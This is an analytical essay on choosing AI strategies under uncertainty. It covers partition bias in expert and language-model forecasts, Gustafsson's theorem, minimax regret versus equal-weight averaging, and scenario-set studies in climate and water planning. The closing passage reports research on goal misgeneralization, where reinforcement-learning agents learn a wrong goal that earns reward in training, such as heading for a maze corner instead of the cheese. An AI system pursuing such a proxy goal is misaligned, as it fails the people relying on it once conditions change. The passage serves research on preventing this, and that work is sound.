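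Li and colleagues used the same three labels throughout, so they did not test whether a longer list moves a model's answers towards equal shares, as Fox and Clemen had tested with people. *Partition, Prompt, Aggregate* describes a test closer to scenario splitting, which divides a population into ever finer groups and checks whether a model's estimates for the groups, weighted by size, add up to its estimate for the whole. Zhu and Griffiths had earlier found, in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, that models' judgments often break the rules of probability in systematic ways that resemble human errors.

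### What expert panels show about AI scenarios

The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the panel behind the 2026 survey, has also asked about three scenarios for the end of 2030. In the slow-progress scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the rapid one, it writes prize-worthy novels and cuts years of research to days or weeks. The moderate scenario falls between the two.

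Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) used scenarios of this kind in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Futurism's *Cloudy Forecast* reports that the study covered 69 economists, 52 AI specialists and 38 superforecasters, and that the economists gave an average of 47% to moderate progress and 14% to rapid progress. For slow progress, Wladawsky-Berger (2026) lists 39% for economists, 38% for AI experts, 45% for superforecasters and 41% for the public.

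Such numbers can easily mislead, as an earlier version of the question shows. In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, Bouchard (2025) noted that the institute had asked what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario in 2030, then reported the average answer as a probability. Experts expected 23% to choose rapid progress. But someone could give that answer either because they were sure 23% would choose it or because they saw a 23% chance that everyone would. The institute corrected its wording in December 2025.

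Bouchard also objected that the list has no scenario in which progress stalls. The OECD's list does, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* shows in its chapter on progress to 2030. Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the survey, replied that panelists were choosing the best match, so anyone who expected a stall could pick slow progress. He added that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already arrived, and that a complete list would need too many scenarios. These are reasonable answers to the objection, but they don't show whether a stall and slow progress would together get more than 39% if they were listed separately.

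The economists' answers are far from a third each, so they were not just dividing by three. Their answers could still have been pulled partway toward a third. Under the simple formula, any pull from zero to 42% fits their averages, and a larger one would make their true probability of rapid progress negative. With a pull of 30%, their true probabilities would be about 41% for slow, 53% for moderate and 6% for rapid progress.

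We can't tell how much of a scenario's probability comes from belief and how much from the length of the list, but giving similar economists a different list would narrow this down. If their answers were pulled 30% of the way toward equal weights, a list with only "rapid" and "not rapid" would have raised the probability of rapid progress from 14% to 19%. Adding a separate stall scenario to the original three would have lowered it to 11.5%, and raised the combined probability of a stall and slow progress from 39% to 44%.

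The difference could change a decision. The economists' figures can illustrate this in the AI table if rapid, moderate and slow progress stand in for Fast, Gradual and Plateau (though slow progress is faster than a plateau). Hedge then has an expected payoff of 56.1 and Wait 54.6. If equal shares have more than about 13% of the weight in each answer, removing their influence puts Wait ahead. Three of the five estimates of this weight from Ding and Feldman's replication exceed 13%.

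Comparisons made with the same list are safer. If the pull is equally strong on two occasions, it shrinks the measured change but doesn't reverse it. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, Forecasting Research asked the same people twice how AI's impact by 2040 would rank on a ten-level scale of technologies. The mean forecast rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters. A pull of constant strength would not explain these increases. Comparing groups is riskier, because better-informed people may feel less pull.

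Any error in the scenario probabilities also affects forecasts that depend on them. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert's probability of an AI-related catastrophe by 2030 that kills more than 10% of people within five years is 0.08% if progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid. With those figures, moving ten percentage points of probability from slow to rapid progress would add about 0.09 percentage points to the overall risk, which is more than the total risk under slow progress.

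Karger and colleagues found that experts differ about AI's economic effects mainly because they disagree about what highly capable AI would do, and less because of how soon they expect it to arrive. In a decision table, the main disagreement is about payoffs, so better scenario probabilities would not resolve it.

### Remedies

The most direct remedy is to give people different lists and compare the answers. Assigning lists at random is better than showing everyone each list in turn, because people remember earlier lists, but it leaves fewer people for each one. Murphy said in 2025 that the institute was testing how framing affects its panel. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reported differences between separately worded questions in an older survey. The median probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 5%, but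 it was 10% when the question specified that the cause would be a human inability to control AI, even though that is the narrower event.

An analyst can easily try many versions of a question with a language model. But *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) reports that asking for several estimates does not always reduce bias in the model's judgments.

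A second approach is to estimate the bias and subtract it. *Partition Dependence and Carryover Biases in Subjective Probability Assessment Surveys* (Prava, Clemen and colleagues, 2016) models each stated probability as a weighted mix of the expert's real belief, the influence of the list, and the influence of two of the expert's earlier answers. The aim is to recover that belief from online or workbook surveys, where no interviewer can question an odd answer. Ding and Feldman's replication found large differences between questions, which is a reason not to reuse a correction from another survey.

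Even a perfect correction recovers only what experts believe, which may be wrong. The economists gave rapid progress a probability of 14%, so removing the pull toward a third would lower it. But Todd's scoring of past forecasts suggests that forecasters have generally expected too little progress. The two errors may partly cancel, so correcting only one could make the forecast worse.

Analysts may also need to combine forecasts from experts who have divided the future differently, which is the subject of *Combining the Opinions of Experts Who Partition Events Differently*. Suppose one expert gives Fast 20% and "not fast" 80%, while another gives Plateau 40% and "no plateau" 60%. If the analyst accepts both, Gradual gets the remaining 40%. But each expert considered a list of two, which pulls both figures towards one half. If each figure is a weighted average, with 30% of the weight on one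 half and 70% on the expert's real belief, the real beliefs would be about 7% for Fast and 36% for Plateau, leaving 57% for Gradual. Combining the answers would not remove the bias, so Gradual, which neither expert considered by name, would get too little probability.

### The objection to priors

Dominitz and Manski doubt that planners should use a precise probability distribution. They criticise Bayesian treatments of missing survey data for requiring a prior, which is a distribution chosen before seeing the relevant evidence. They say there is commonly "little credible basis to choose a prior". Manski's general principle is that stronger assumptions make conclusions less credible. An exact probability for each AI scenario is a strong assumption, and averaging many experts' answers doesn't justify it if the individual answers had no credible basis.

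But Dominitz and Manski also object to ignoring credible information, and a planner can use evidence without claiming that much precision. In the AI table, Hedge has the highest expected payoff, or ties for it, whenever the probability of Fast is between 10% and one third and the probability of Plateau is at most 38%. A planner who can defend those limits doesn't need exact probabilities. Splitting Plateau into copies doesn't change this result as long as the 38% limit applies to their combined probability.

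She still has to get the limits from somebody. *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* reports two studies in which untrained people gave lower and upper probabilities instead of single figures. Their answers still depended on how the question divided the possibilities. A panel that gives ranges would therefore need a rival list just as much as one that gives exact probabilities.

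## Can any acceptable rule ignore copies, and what does it cost?

Several rules ignore copied scenarios, but each has some other fault. Gustafsson proved that any such rule must break at least one of four other requirements, all of which look reasonable. An analyst who wants a rule that ignores copies therefore has to decide which of them to give up.

### Gustafsson's proof

The theorem combines partition invariance with four conditions:

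- **Pairwise symmetry.** Two options tie if they are the only ones available and exchanging the payoffs of two scenarios, neither more probable than the other, turns one option into the other.
- **Expansion consistency.** This is Milnor's row adjunction under another name: adding an option does not change how the existing ones rank.
- **Transitivity.** If one option is at least as good as another, and that one is at least as good as a third, the first is at least as good as the third.
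- **Strong dominance.** An option ranks strictly higher than another if it is at least as good in every scenario and better in at least one.

Binmore had called a similar list indispensable, but his dominance condition applied only when one option is better than another in every scenario. Gustafsson's stronger version of that condition makes the list contradictory. His three options have the same payoff pattern as Early, Late and Broad, with 2 as the high payoff and 1 as the low one, so the same names are used here.

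1. As in the proof of Hurwicz's result, Early and Late tie by symmetry when the only scenarios are Fast and Not fast, and by partition invariance they still tie after a split of Not fast into Gradual and Plateau. Early then pays 2, 1 and 1, and Late pays 1, 2 and 2.
2. Add Broad, which pays 2, 2 and 1. By expansion consistency Early and Late still tie.
3. Now suppose that only Late and Broad are available. Exchanging Fast and Plateau turns one into the other, so they tie, and by expansion consistency they also tie when Early is on the menu.
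4. With all three available, Early ties with Late and Late ties with Broad. By transitivity, Early ties with Broad. But Broad pays more than Early in Gradual and the same elsewhere, so strong dominance puts Broad ahead.

Gustafsson argues that pairwise symmetry doesn't assume equal probabilities, since maximin, the Hurwicz rule and minimax regret all satisfy it too. A rule can treat two scenarios alike in a pair of simple cases without giving scenarios equal weight in general.

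The theorem is a problem only for people who decline to give probabilities, because Bayesians avoid the contradiction at step 3. If a planner gives Fast a probability of one half and Gradual and Plateau a quarter each, Early and Late tie at 1.5 both before and after the split. But Fast is more probable than Plateau, so pairwise symmetry doesn't apply to Late and Broad. Broad wins by 1.75 to 1.5.

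### Does the objection to equal weights prove too much?

Gustafsson concludes that the usual objection to equal weights "proves too much", because it would also rule out every plausible rival. He says that maximin and the Hurwicz rule violate strong dominance, leximin violates partition invariance, and a cautious rule called the protective criterion violates transitivity. Minimax regret violates expansion consistency and strong dominance.

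Equal weights are still sensitive to copies, as Gustafsson says. But given the theorem, we can't reject them for counting copies and assume that a faultless alternative exists. Whether minimax regret is a plausible alternative depends on how bad its two violations are.

Philosophers have contested both of the conditions it breaks. Schwarz, in *Gustafsson on decision-making under ignorance*, cites Lara Buchak's argument that risk-averse people need not obey strong dominance and Amartya Sen's argument that polite people need not obey expansion consistency. For example, a polite guest might take a medium slice of cake only if a larger one is on the plate. But Schwarz adds that neither argument applies to someone who cares only about immediate pleasure, and the five conditions still contradict one another for that person.

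Schwarz concludes more broadly that every rule for choosing without probabilities is terrible, so people should form probabilities. Suppose you find a plastic bag in a park, and someone offers you a million pounds unless it holds a red tetrahedron inscribed "R.H.S." in green ink, in which case you pay a penny. Under maximin you would reject the offer. Under minimax regret you would accept it, since refusing could cost you a million pounds and accepting could cost at most a penny. But if the bet were reversed, so that you won a million pounds if the bag held the tetrahedron and paid £1,000 if it didn't, you would still accept under minimax regret, and also if you weighted the two cases equally. Both rules go wrong here because they leave out what everybody knows, that the bag almost certainly doesn't hold such a tetrahedron.

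### A dominated option can tie for first place

| Option | Fast | Gradual | Plateau | Largest regret | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Early | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.33 |
| Late | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.67 |
| Broad | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.67 |

The best payoff in every scenario is 2, and each option's largest shortfall from it is one point. Minimax regret therefore gives a three-way tie, and a planner who picks among tied options at random could choose Early, even though Broad never does worse than Early and sometimes does better. Averaging with equal weights puts Broad a third of a point ahead of Early.

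Both the failure and partition invariance arise because a maximum is the same whether an option falls short in one scenario or in two. That would be desirable if Gradual and Plateau were copies, but they are different futures, and Early does badly in both.

At worst, minimax regret ranks a dominated option equal to the option that dominates it. It never ranks the dominated option higher, because that option's regret is at least as large in every scenario.

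### An option nobody chooses can change the choice

Menu dependence can do more harm. Suppose the government in the AI table could also launch a crash programme that bets nearly everything on fast progress. This option scores 130 if progress is fast, 20 if it is gradual and −30 on a plateau, which extends the original scale at both ends.

| Option | Fast | Gradual | Plateau | Largest regret before | Largest regret with Crash | Average |
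|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Prepare | 80 | 50 | 20 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Hedge | 60 | 60 | 50 | 20 | 70 | 56.7 |
| Wait | 10 | 55 | 70 | 70 | 120 | 45 |
| Crash | 130 | 20 | −30 | – | 100 | 40 |

Adding Crash makes minimax regret switch from Hedge to Prepare, though it doesn't choose Crash itself. Crash raises the best payoff in Fast from 80 to 130, which adds 50 points to every other option's regret there. Prepare had no regret in Fast and 50 in Plateau, so its maximum regret stays at 50, while Hedge's rises above 50. The equal-weight average still picks Hedge, because adding Crash doesn't change the other options' payoffs.

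An analyst can use the gap between two options' largest regrets to check whether a new option could reverse their ranking. If the new option beats the best existing payoff by at most $d$ in any scenario, it raises an existing option's largest regret by at most $d$ and never lowers it. Hedge's largest regret was 30 points below Prepare's, so Hedge stays ahead as long as $d$ is below 30. If Crash had a payoff of 105 in Fast, Hedge would still be ahead. At 110 the two would tie, and above 110 Prepare would be ahead.

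Anderson and Zachary prove that adding an option can make minimax regret select any existing option that is the sole best in some scenario. Wait has the largest regret in the original AI table, but minimax regret selects it after the addition of an option that yields 140 in Plateau and nothing elsewhere. The largest regrets are then 120 for Prepare, 90 for Hedge, 70 for Wait and 80 for the new option. An analyst can therefore steer minimax regret to Prepare, Hedge or Wait by adding options, much as repeating scenarios steers equal-weight averaging.

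Anderson and Zachary worry about this because planners often choose among projects that firms propose, and a firm could submit one proposal to help another get chosen. Britain's electricity network operator has used minimax regret in its yearly choice of which reinforcement projects to start. In one of their examples, a planner can build any combination of projects X, Y and Z, and the costs add up. Under minimax regret, the planner builds Y alone. If Z is unavailable, the planner builds X and Y, even though Z was not going to be built. When Z is available, building Y and Z together is the cheapest option in one scenario, which raises the regret of building X and Y in that scenario from 1 to 3.

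Comparing options two at a time creates a further problem, because minimax regret can then rank them in a cycle. Sinn's rotated tickets pay 80, 50 and 20 (A), 20, 80 and 50 (B), and 50, 20 and 80 (C). If only A and B are available, A's largest regret is 30 and B's is 60, so A wins. By the same arithmetic, B beats C and C beats A. When all three are available, they tie. An analyst who narrows down AI strategies by comparing them in pairs could therefore get a winner that depends on the order of the comparisons, and should instead calculate regrets over all the options at once.

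Minimax regret still meets the weaker requirement, so adding an option that is never the sole best does not change how it ranks the others. *Maximin Safety* (2015) points out that this makes it immune to decoys, which are inferior options that sellers add to make a similar product look good. Theorists have largely settled for the weaker requirement. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026), for example, adopts it and calls the failure of the full one well known. The weaker requirement does not cover Crash, because Crash is the sole best option in Fast.

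Changing the formula doesn't help either if the rule still uses only regrets. Anderson and Zachary show that with at least three options, any continuous rule that scores options by their regrets and avoids menu dependence is equivalent to minimising expected cost under some fixed probabilities. If the rule also treats scenarios symmetrically, those probabilities are equal, so copying a scenario gives it more weight.

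### Why the menu might matter

Manski (2008), in *Partial Prescriptions For Decisions With Partial Knowledge*, questions why choices should be consistent between menus. A farmer choosing among corn, soy and leaving the land fallow wants a good result from those three options. He gains nothing from knowing that his choice is consistent with the one he would have made from a different list. Manski argues that advice should help people do well in the problem they actually face, a principle he calls respect for actuality. Chernoff had objected to minimax regret on the grounds that an undesirable option should not influence the choice among the rest. Manski replies that Chernoff relied on introspection and did not show that minimax regret leads to worse outcomes.

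A defender of minimax regret who gives this reply also loses an objection to equal weights. Manski's principle rules out appeals to other sets of states, so a planner who adopts it can't complain that equal weights give different answers for different scenario lists. Manski accepts that the principle protects both rules. When there are no probabilities, he regards any undominated option as a rational choice, and he offers minimax regret as one reasonable rule among several.

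A defender who keeps partition invariance but drops expansion consistency needs a reason to treat columns differently from rows, and there is a fairly good one. Splitting Plateau according to whether there is life on Mars gives a new description of the same decision. Adding Crash gives the government a new option, so it faces a different decision. A defender can require the same answer however a decision is described, without requiring anything about how answers to different decisions relate.

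Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, goes further and uses menu dependence to identify ambiguity, where a person's choices don't reflect settled probabilities. On this account, the switch from Hedge to Prepare is a sign of the ignorance that led the planner to use minimax regret. This explains the switch, but a planner may still dislike it.

Hedge's extra regret is real if the government could run the Crash programme, because choosing Hedge would then leave it 70 points short of what it could have had under fast progress. If the government lacks the money or the legal powers, Crash should not be among the options. But AI strategists often can't say exactly which policies are feasible, so their judgement about an extreme policy can decide the choice between two moderate ones. An analyst who uses minimax regret therefore depends less on how the scenarios were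 divided, but more on which options were listed.

### Repairs

The dominance failure is easy to fix. Manski would remove dominated options before applying any rule, which in Gustafsson's example eliminates Early and leaves Late and Broad tied. Copying a scenario neither creates nor removes dominance, so minimax regret with this filter is still partition invariant. Removing Early also doesn't change the regrets of the remaining options, because the option that dominates it does at least as well in every scenario. The filter therefore changes the result of minimax regret only by discarding some of the options that tied for first place.

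Gustafsson's theorem implies that the repaired rule must still violate at least one of its conditions, and the rule violates expansion consistency. Early and Late tie when they are the only options, but adding Broad rules out Early but not Late. Broad is not the sole best option in any scenario, so the rule violates even the weaker requirement that plain minimax regret satisfies.

A small change in one score can also get a dominated option past the filter. If Early scored 2.01 in Fast, Broad would no longer dominate it, and the two would tie for first place, each with a largest regret of 1. Yet Broad would score only a hundredth of a point less than Early in Fast and a whole point more in Gradual, and few people would be indifferent between them.

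Breaking ties by the next-largest regret deals with both versions. In the original example, Early's regrets from largest to smallest are 1, 1 and 0, while Late and Broad each have 1, 0 and 0, so Early comes last. With 2.01 in Fast, Broad's second-largest regret is 0.01 and Early's is 1, so Broad wins.

But the tie-breaker makes copies matter again. When the only scenarios are Fast and Not fast, Early and Late each have a regret of 1 in one scenario and 0 in the other.

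| Scenarios listed | Early, regrets in order | Late, regrets in order | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, Not fast | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | Tie |
| Not fast listed twice | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | Late |
| Fast listed twice | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0 | Early |

Somebody who controls the list can therefore decide a tie either way. In the AI table, however, Hedge leads by 30 points, so the tie-breaker is never used and no number of exact copies can change the choice. Maskin proposes a weaker form of partition invariance that similarly allows copies to matter when options share a payoff. It applies only if no payoff of one option, in any scenario, equals a payoff of another. Leximin satisfies it because the options' worst payoffs then always differ, which leaves no ties to break.

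An analyst can do better by deleting exact copies before breaking ties. Early and Late then tie however often anyone repeats a scenario, and dominated options still lose. This method still violates expansion consistency. When Broad is added to the menu, Gradual and Plateau are no longer copies, and Late moves ahead of Early. But anyone who uses minimax regret has already accepted menu dependence.

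A defender of equal weights can also delete copies before averaging, with the same drawback. Equal weighting and minimax regret still differ when the copies are imperfect. A second version of Plateau that differs by a hundredth of a point gets as much weight in the average as any other scenario, but it can affect the minimax regret choice only if the largest regrets are tied or nearly tied.

None of this stops Crash from displacing Hedge. Anderson and Zachary consider a rule that might, which compares each option with the median payoff in a scenario instead of the best. They note that an artificial option with extreme payoffs has less influence on this rule. With Crash included, the medians are 70, 52.5 and 35. Hedge falls at most 10 points below the median and Prepare at most 15, so the rule still ranks Hedge first. It also ignores copied scenarios, since each scenario has its own median,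 but it does not ignore copied options. If an analyst lists Prepare three times in the original AI table, perhaps as three versions of one policy, Prepare's payoffs become the medians and the rule picks Prepare. Under ordinary minimax regret, listing an option again has no effect.

### Distinguishing scenarios by their outcomes

Sensitivity to the list of scenarios would not be a fault if there were a non-arbitrary list. As already described, Gustafsson suggests distinguishing scenarios by the outcomes of possible options. This needs a test for when outcomes differ, and he proposes that two outcomes are the same if and only if rationality requires people to be indifferent between them.

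He doubts the suggestion himself because it would probably "explode" the number of states. He claims only to have shown that everyone faces the problem, not to have solved it.

The explosion is a much bigger problem for equal weights than for minimax regret. If the available options don't differ across the extra scenarios, those scenarios are copies, and minimax regret gives the same answer for the enormous list as for the short one. Equal weights give an event more influence the more ways it can happen. Schwarz gives the example of a person who has seen 1,000 ravens, all black, and must bet on whether the next one will be black. There are more ways for a raven to be some other colour, and the outcomes of possible options could differ across those ways, so the rule seems to recommend betting against black. He adds that the number of states is probably infinite, in which case it isn't clear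 what an equal share would be.

Schwarz is more hopeful about combining equal weights with White's condition that the evidence must be neutral between the scenarios. A thousand black ravens are not neutral evidence, so that version would avoid the bad bet. But he doesn't regard it as a rule for deciding without probabilities, because it first requires the planner to adopt some.

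## Are the variants in a scenario set really copies?

Minimax regret is unaffected by a split only if the new scenarios have the same payoffs as the old one. But people usually write a variant because they think it differs in some important way, and that difference may help some options more than others.

Suppose an analyst splits the Fast scenario by whether rapid progress comes with early warning signs. A government that hedged can adjust in time if the signs appear, and it then does better than one that spent heavily from the start, but it can't catch up if they don't appear.

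| Option | Fast, warning | Fast, no warning | Gradual | Plateau | Largest regret |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Prepare | 80 | 80 | 50 | 20 | 50 |
| Hedge | 100 | 20 | 60 | 50 | 60 |
| Wait | 10 | 10 | 55 | 70 | 90 |

In each row, the two Fast payoffs average to the original 80, 60 or 10, yet the minimax-regret choice changes from Hedge to Prepare. Hedge's regret in Fast was 20 points, but it is now 60 if there is no warning. Prepare's regret is 20 if there is a warning, but its largest regret is still 50, in Plateau.

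Averaging doesn't distinguish this split from a pair of exact copies. With equal weights on the four columns, Prepare and Hedge tie, as they did when the analyst listed Fast twice.

Splitting a scenario into versions whose payoffs average back to the original can raise an option's largest regret but never lower it. Here the split raises the largest regrets of Hedge and Wait and leaves Prepare's unchanged. If the warning really is in doubt, the split is an improvement, because under fast progress a hedging government would get either the best result or 60 points less, never the 20 points less shown in the original table.

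The versions have to differ a lot to change the choice. If Hedge scores $60+x$ with warning and $60-x$ without, minimax regret still selects Hedge as long as $x$ is below 30. The analyst therefore doesn't need to know the exact payoffs, only whether $x$ is below 30.

A difference between two scenarios doesn't affect regret if it changes every option's payoff by the same amount, however large. If a trade war took 40 points off every payoff in one version of Fast, the two versions would still be copies for minimax regret.

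### Errors in the scores

Scores for AI strategies are rough estimates, so an analyst who scores the same future twice will probably get different payoffs. Minimax regret then uses whichever version happens to make an option look worst.

Suppose the scores for Gradual and Plateau are accurate. In Fast, Prepare's true lead over Hedge is 20 points, but each estimate of that lead has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 20. (Errors of about 14 points in each option's payoff would produce this.) Minimax regret wrongly picks Prepare if any version of Fast puts Hedge more than 50 points behind, so each extra version makes this mistake more likely.

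| Versions of Fast, scored separately | Average largest error, in standard deviations | Average largest estimate of Prepare's lead | Chance of picking Prepare |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0 | 20 | 7% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 31.3 | 13% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 43.3 | 29% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 50.8 | 50% |

The figure for two versions is easy to derive. The larger of two errors is their average plus half the distance between them:

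$$\max(e_1,e_2)=\frac{e_1+e_2}{2}+\frac{|e_1-e_2|}{2}.$$

The expected average of the errors is zero. The difference $e_1-e_2$ is normal with variance 2, so its expected absolute value is $2/\sqrt{\pi}$, and half of that is about 0.56.

With estimated payoffs, minimax regret therefore penalises options that do badly in heavily split futures. The effect is small if the errors are small compared with the gap between the options. If the errors have a standard deviation of 10 instead of 20, the chance of wrongly picking Prepare is about 1% even with ten versions. In a table where two options are close, much smaller errors could change the choice.

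Errors affect averages in the opposite way. The average of ten separate estimates of Prepare's lead has a standard deviation of about 6.3 points, compared with 20 for a single estimate. An analyst who averages over ten versions of Fast gives Fast too much weight but scores it more accurately.

Regret has another upward bias, even without copies, because the best payoff in a column is the largest of several estimates. If three options are equally good in some scenario and each payoff has an independent error with a standard deviation of 10, the highest estimate is on average 8.5 points above the truth. Each option's estimated regret is then 8.5 points on average, although its true regret is zero.

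### Scoring shared causes once

The remedy for copies is to score their common features once and use that score in every version. If heavy preparation helps in Fast because safety staff are already in place, the analyst should estimate that benefit once, however many versions of Fast are listed. The estimate may be wrong, but the error will be the same in every version, so the largest error no longer grows with the number of versions.

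Partial sharing also reduces the average largest error. If all versions share a fraction $\rho$ of the error variance, the average largest error is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. With ten versions and three quarters of the variance shared, it falls from 1.54 standard deviations to 0.77, and the average largest estimate of Prepare's lead falls from 50.8 to about 35.

An analyst must still decide whether a difference in scores reflects different futures or disagreement about the same one. Scores of 100 and 20 for Hedge might describe futures with and without warning, and the analyst should then keep both. But if two experts gave those scores to the same future, the analyst should average them to 60, and Hedge remains the choice. To check, the analyst can have two people score each version. If their scores for the same version differ as much as the scores for different versions, there is little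 reason to treat the versions as separate scenarios.

This checking is feasible because a minimax regret choice usually depends on only a few scenarios. Anderson and Zachary prove that if the decision is a single number, such as how much generating capacity to buy, at most two scenarios determine the answer. If the decision consists of $n$ numbers, at most $n+1$ scenarios do. Their proof assumes that a compromise between two decisions never costs more than the more expensive of the two. There is no such limit for choices among separate projects, and in one of their examples the choice among three projects depends on five scenarios.

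In Anderson and Zachary's capacity model, costs depend on the gap between capacity and demand, and deleting a scenario whose demand lies between those of two others has no effect. They conclude that planners who avoid probabilities mostly swap the problem of choosing them for that of choosing extreme scenarios. They add that in 2021 the expert panel reviewing Britain's capacity advice was concerned about how extreme the two deciding scenarios were.

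### Tests with different scenario sets

McPhail, Maier and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of Scenario Selection on Robustness*, tested how much the choice of scenarios matters in a standard exercise from water planning. A fictional town releases phosphorus into a lake, which can tip into a polluted state. Each option sets how much the town may release each year for a century. The researchers scored 4,611 options on 300 sets of 20 to 100 scenarios, using 11 rules that included minimax regret and the plain average.

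They built the sets in three ways. Some sets spread scenarios evenly over all plausible conditions, and some placed them along a line from the best conditions to the worst. Others contained many samples around each of four distinct futures, much like a list with many variants of a few basic stories.

The options' scores often differed by more than 10% between designs, but their rankings changed little under most of the rules. McPhail and colleagues compared the rankings using a rank correlation that is 1 if two sets of scenarios rank every pair of options in the same order and −1 if they rank every pair in the opposite order. The exceptions they describe involve rules based on percentiles or on the best case, not minimax regret or the plain average. The number of scenarios also had little effect on the rankings.

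This result is less reassuring for AI strategy than it looks. McPhail and colleagues ranked the options on one measure at a time: phosphorus, reliability (how often pollution stays below the threshold) or economic benefit. An option that allows less pollution will tend to do better on phosphorus in any scenario, so a stable ranking is unsurprising. But in the AI table, Prepare is the best option in Fast and the worst in Plateau. A correlation across thousands of options is also weak evidence about which option ranks first, since swapping the top two of 4,611 options would lower the correlation by less than a millionth.

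Scores for economic benefit, which changes smoothly with the conditions, were more alike across designs than those for phosphorus and reliability, which can jump when the lake tips. Near such a threshold, two scenarios with almost the same description can have very different payoffs. An analyst who calls two AI scenarios near-copies because their stories are similar could therefore be wrong, for example if a slightly later breakthrough leaves just enough time to pass a law.

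Other studies found larger effects on decisions. McPhail and colleagues describe a 2012 airport-planning experiment in which a fixed plan did better than an adaptive one when the scenarios covered a narrow range of demand, and worse when they covered a wide range. In *Evaluating the sensitivity of robust water resource developments to climate change scenarios*, Geressu, Siderius and colleagues (2022) studied reservoir management in a Tanzanian river basin and found important differences between designs optimised for different groups of climate scenarios.

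These studies mostly change which conditions the scenarios cover, so they don't isolate the effect of copying. They do show that leaving out probabilities doesn't make a scenario set neutral. *Can exploratory modeling of water scarcity vulnerabilities and robustness be scenario neutral?* argues that water planning analyses without likelihoods still contain implicit assumptions about the range and independence of the uncertain factors.

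### Climate policy across 100 models

*Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (Rennels, Errickson and colleagues, 2026) applies minimax regret to 100 scenarios, an unusually large set. Each scenario is a model structure that combines one of five projections of population, economic growth and emissions with one of two climate models, one of two models of the cost of cutting emissions and one of five models of climate damage. Rennels and colleagues also calculated the best emissions policy for each structure, which gave them 100 options to compare.

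The minimax regret policy brings net carbon dioxide emissions to zero by 2050. Its expected peak warming averages 2.2°C across the 100 structures and never exceeds 2.6°C, while expected peak warming across all the candidate policies reaches as high as 5°C. When Rennels and colleagues instead gave every structure equal probability, the policy with the highest expected welfare reached net zero nearly 30 years later.

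The choice of rule probably explains less of the 30-year gap than it first appears to. Rennels and colleagues also selected the candidate with the lowest average regret, and it too reaches zero emissions in 2050. As Anderson and Zachary point out, minimising average regret is the same as minimising average cost, because the best result in each scenario doesn't depend on which option the planner picks. So the candidate with the lowest average regret should also have the highest average welfare. When applied to the same 100 candidates, equal weights and minimax regret therefore both lead to zero emissions by 2050.

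Rennels and colleagues designed the slower policy to do well on average across all the structures. It isn't one of the 100 candidates, each of which is the best policy for one structure. The researchers did not search as freely for the policy with the smallest maximum regret, so we can't tell how much the two rules' results would differ if both were applied to all possible policies.

The weights in an average over these structures also depend on how the damage models are counted. Two of the five are different specifications from the same meta-analysis, so that meta-analysis gets 40% of the weight. If it were counted once, it would get 25%, and the model in which warming slows economic growth would rise from 20% to 25%. Minimax regret has no such weights, but the growth model strongly influences its answer because scenarios in which damage persistently lowers growth dominate the highest regrets.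 Over all pairs of policies and structures, emitting about 500 billion tonnes too much carbon causes roughly four times as much regret on average as emitting that much too little, and about 15 times as much in the worst case.

Over long periods, the growth model without a limit gives some cold countries benefits from warming worth thousands of times their baseline economic output. Rennels and colleagues therefore capped the gain for any country in any year at 500% of baseline output. The cap is reasonable, but it is a judgement about the model that dominates the largest regrets.

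The design also has two strengths. Each damage model appears in 20 structures, so an error in it affects all 20 in the same way, which amounts to scoring a shared cause once. Rennels and colleagues measure regret against the best policy for each structure, so adding another candidate policy doesn't change the regrets of the existing ones. The crash programme displaced Hedge in the AI table, but an added policy couldn't have a similar effect here.

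Rennels and colleagues still use probabilities within each structure. They average welfare over draws of the models' uncertain parameters before they calculate any regret, and one of the climate models alone has 93,995 sampled settings. A draw in which warming does severe damage is therefore averaged with milder ones. If they listed the draws separately and compared each policy with the best one for each draw, the largest regrets could rise but not fall. So they are cautious about disagreements between published models but rely on probabilities for the uncertainty within each model.

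### Rare but decisive cases

Rennels and colleagues could list every combination of their models. In other problems, the scenarios that separate good options from bad ones are so rare that a list may miss them. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), by Abdel Sadek and colleagues, studies this problem in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. It looks at programs that learn the wrong goal because that goal usually earns the same reward as the right one.

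One of their tasks is a maze in which a simulated mouse earns a reward for reaching cheese. If the cheese is nearly always in the top left corner, a mouse that heads for the corner does almost as well in training as one that looks for cheese. Only mazes with the cheese elsewhere can distinguish the two. If these mazes make up a share $\alpha$ of the training set and rewards range from 0 to 1, heading for the corner lowers the average reward by at most $\alpha$. If training stops once the average reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the maximum, and $\alpha$ is no larger than $\varepsilon$, it can stop with a mouse that still heads for the corner.

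Minimax regret rules this out in theory. The program can see which maze it is in, so a single policy can be the best in every maze and have zero regret in all of them. A policy whose regret is at most $\varepsilon$ in every maze will also be within $\varepsilon$ of the best average reward on any mix of mazes, even if decisive mazes become common later.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in three kinds of maze, varying the share of decisive mazes in training from 0.001% to 10%. One training method used mazes drawn at random, which amounts to maximising the average. Others kept a store of mazes with high estimated regret and trained on those more often. The tests then used only decisive mazes.

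| Task | Wrong goal | Decisive share at which average-based training stopped failing |
|---|---|---:|
| Find cheese, usually in the corner | Go to the corner | about 10% |
| Find cheese, usually on a dish | Go to the dish | about 1% |
| Collect keys to open chests | Collect more keys than needed | about 10% |

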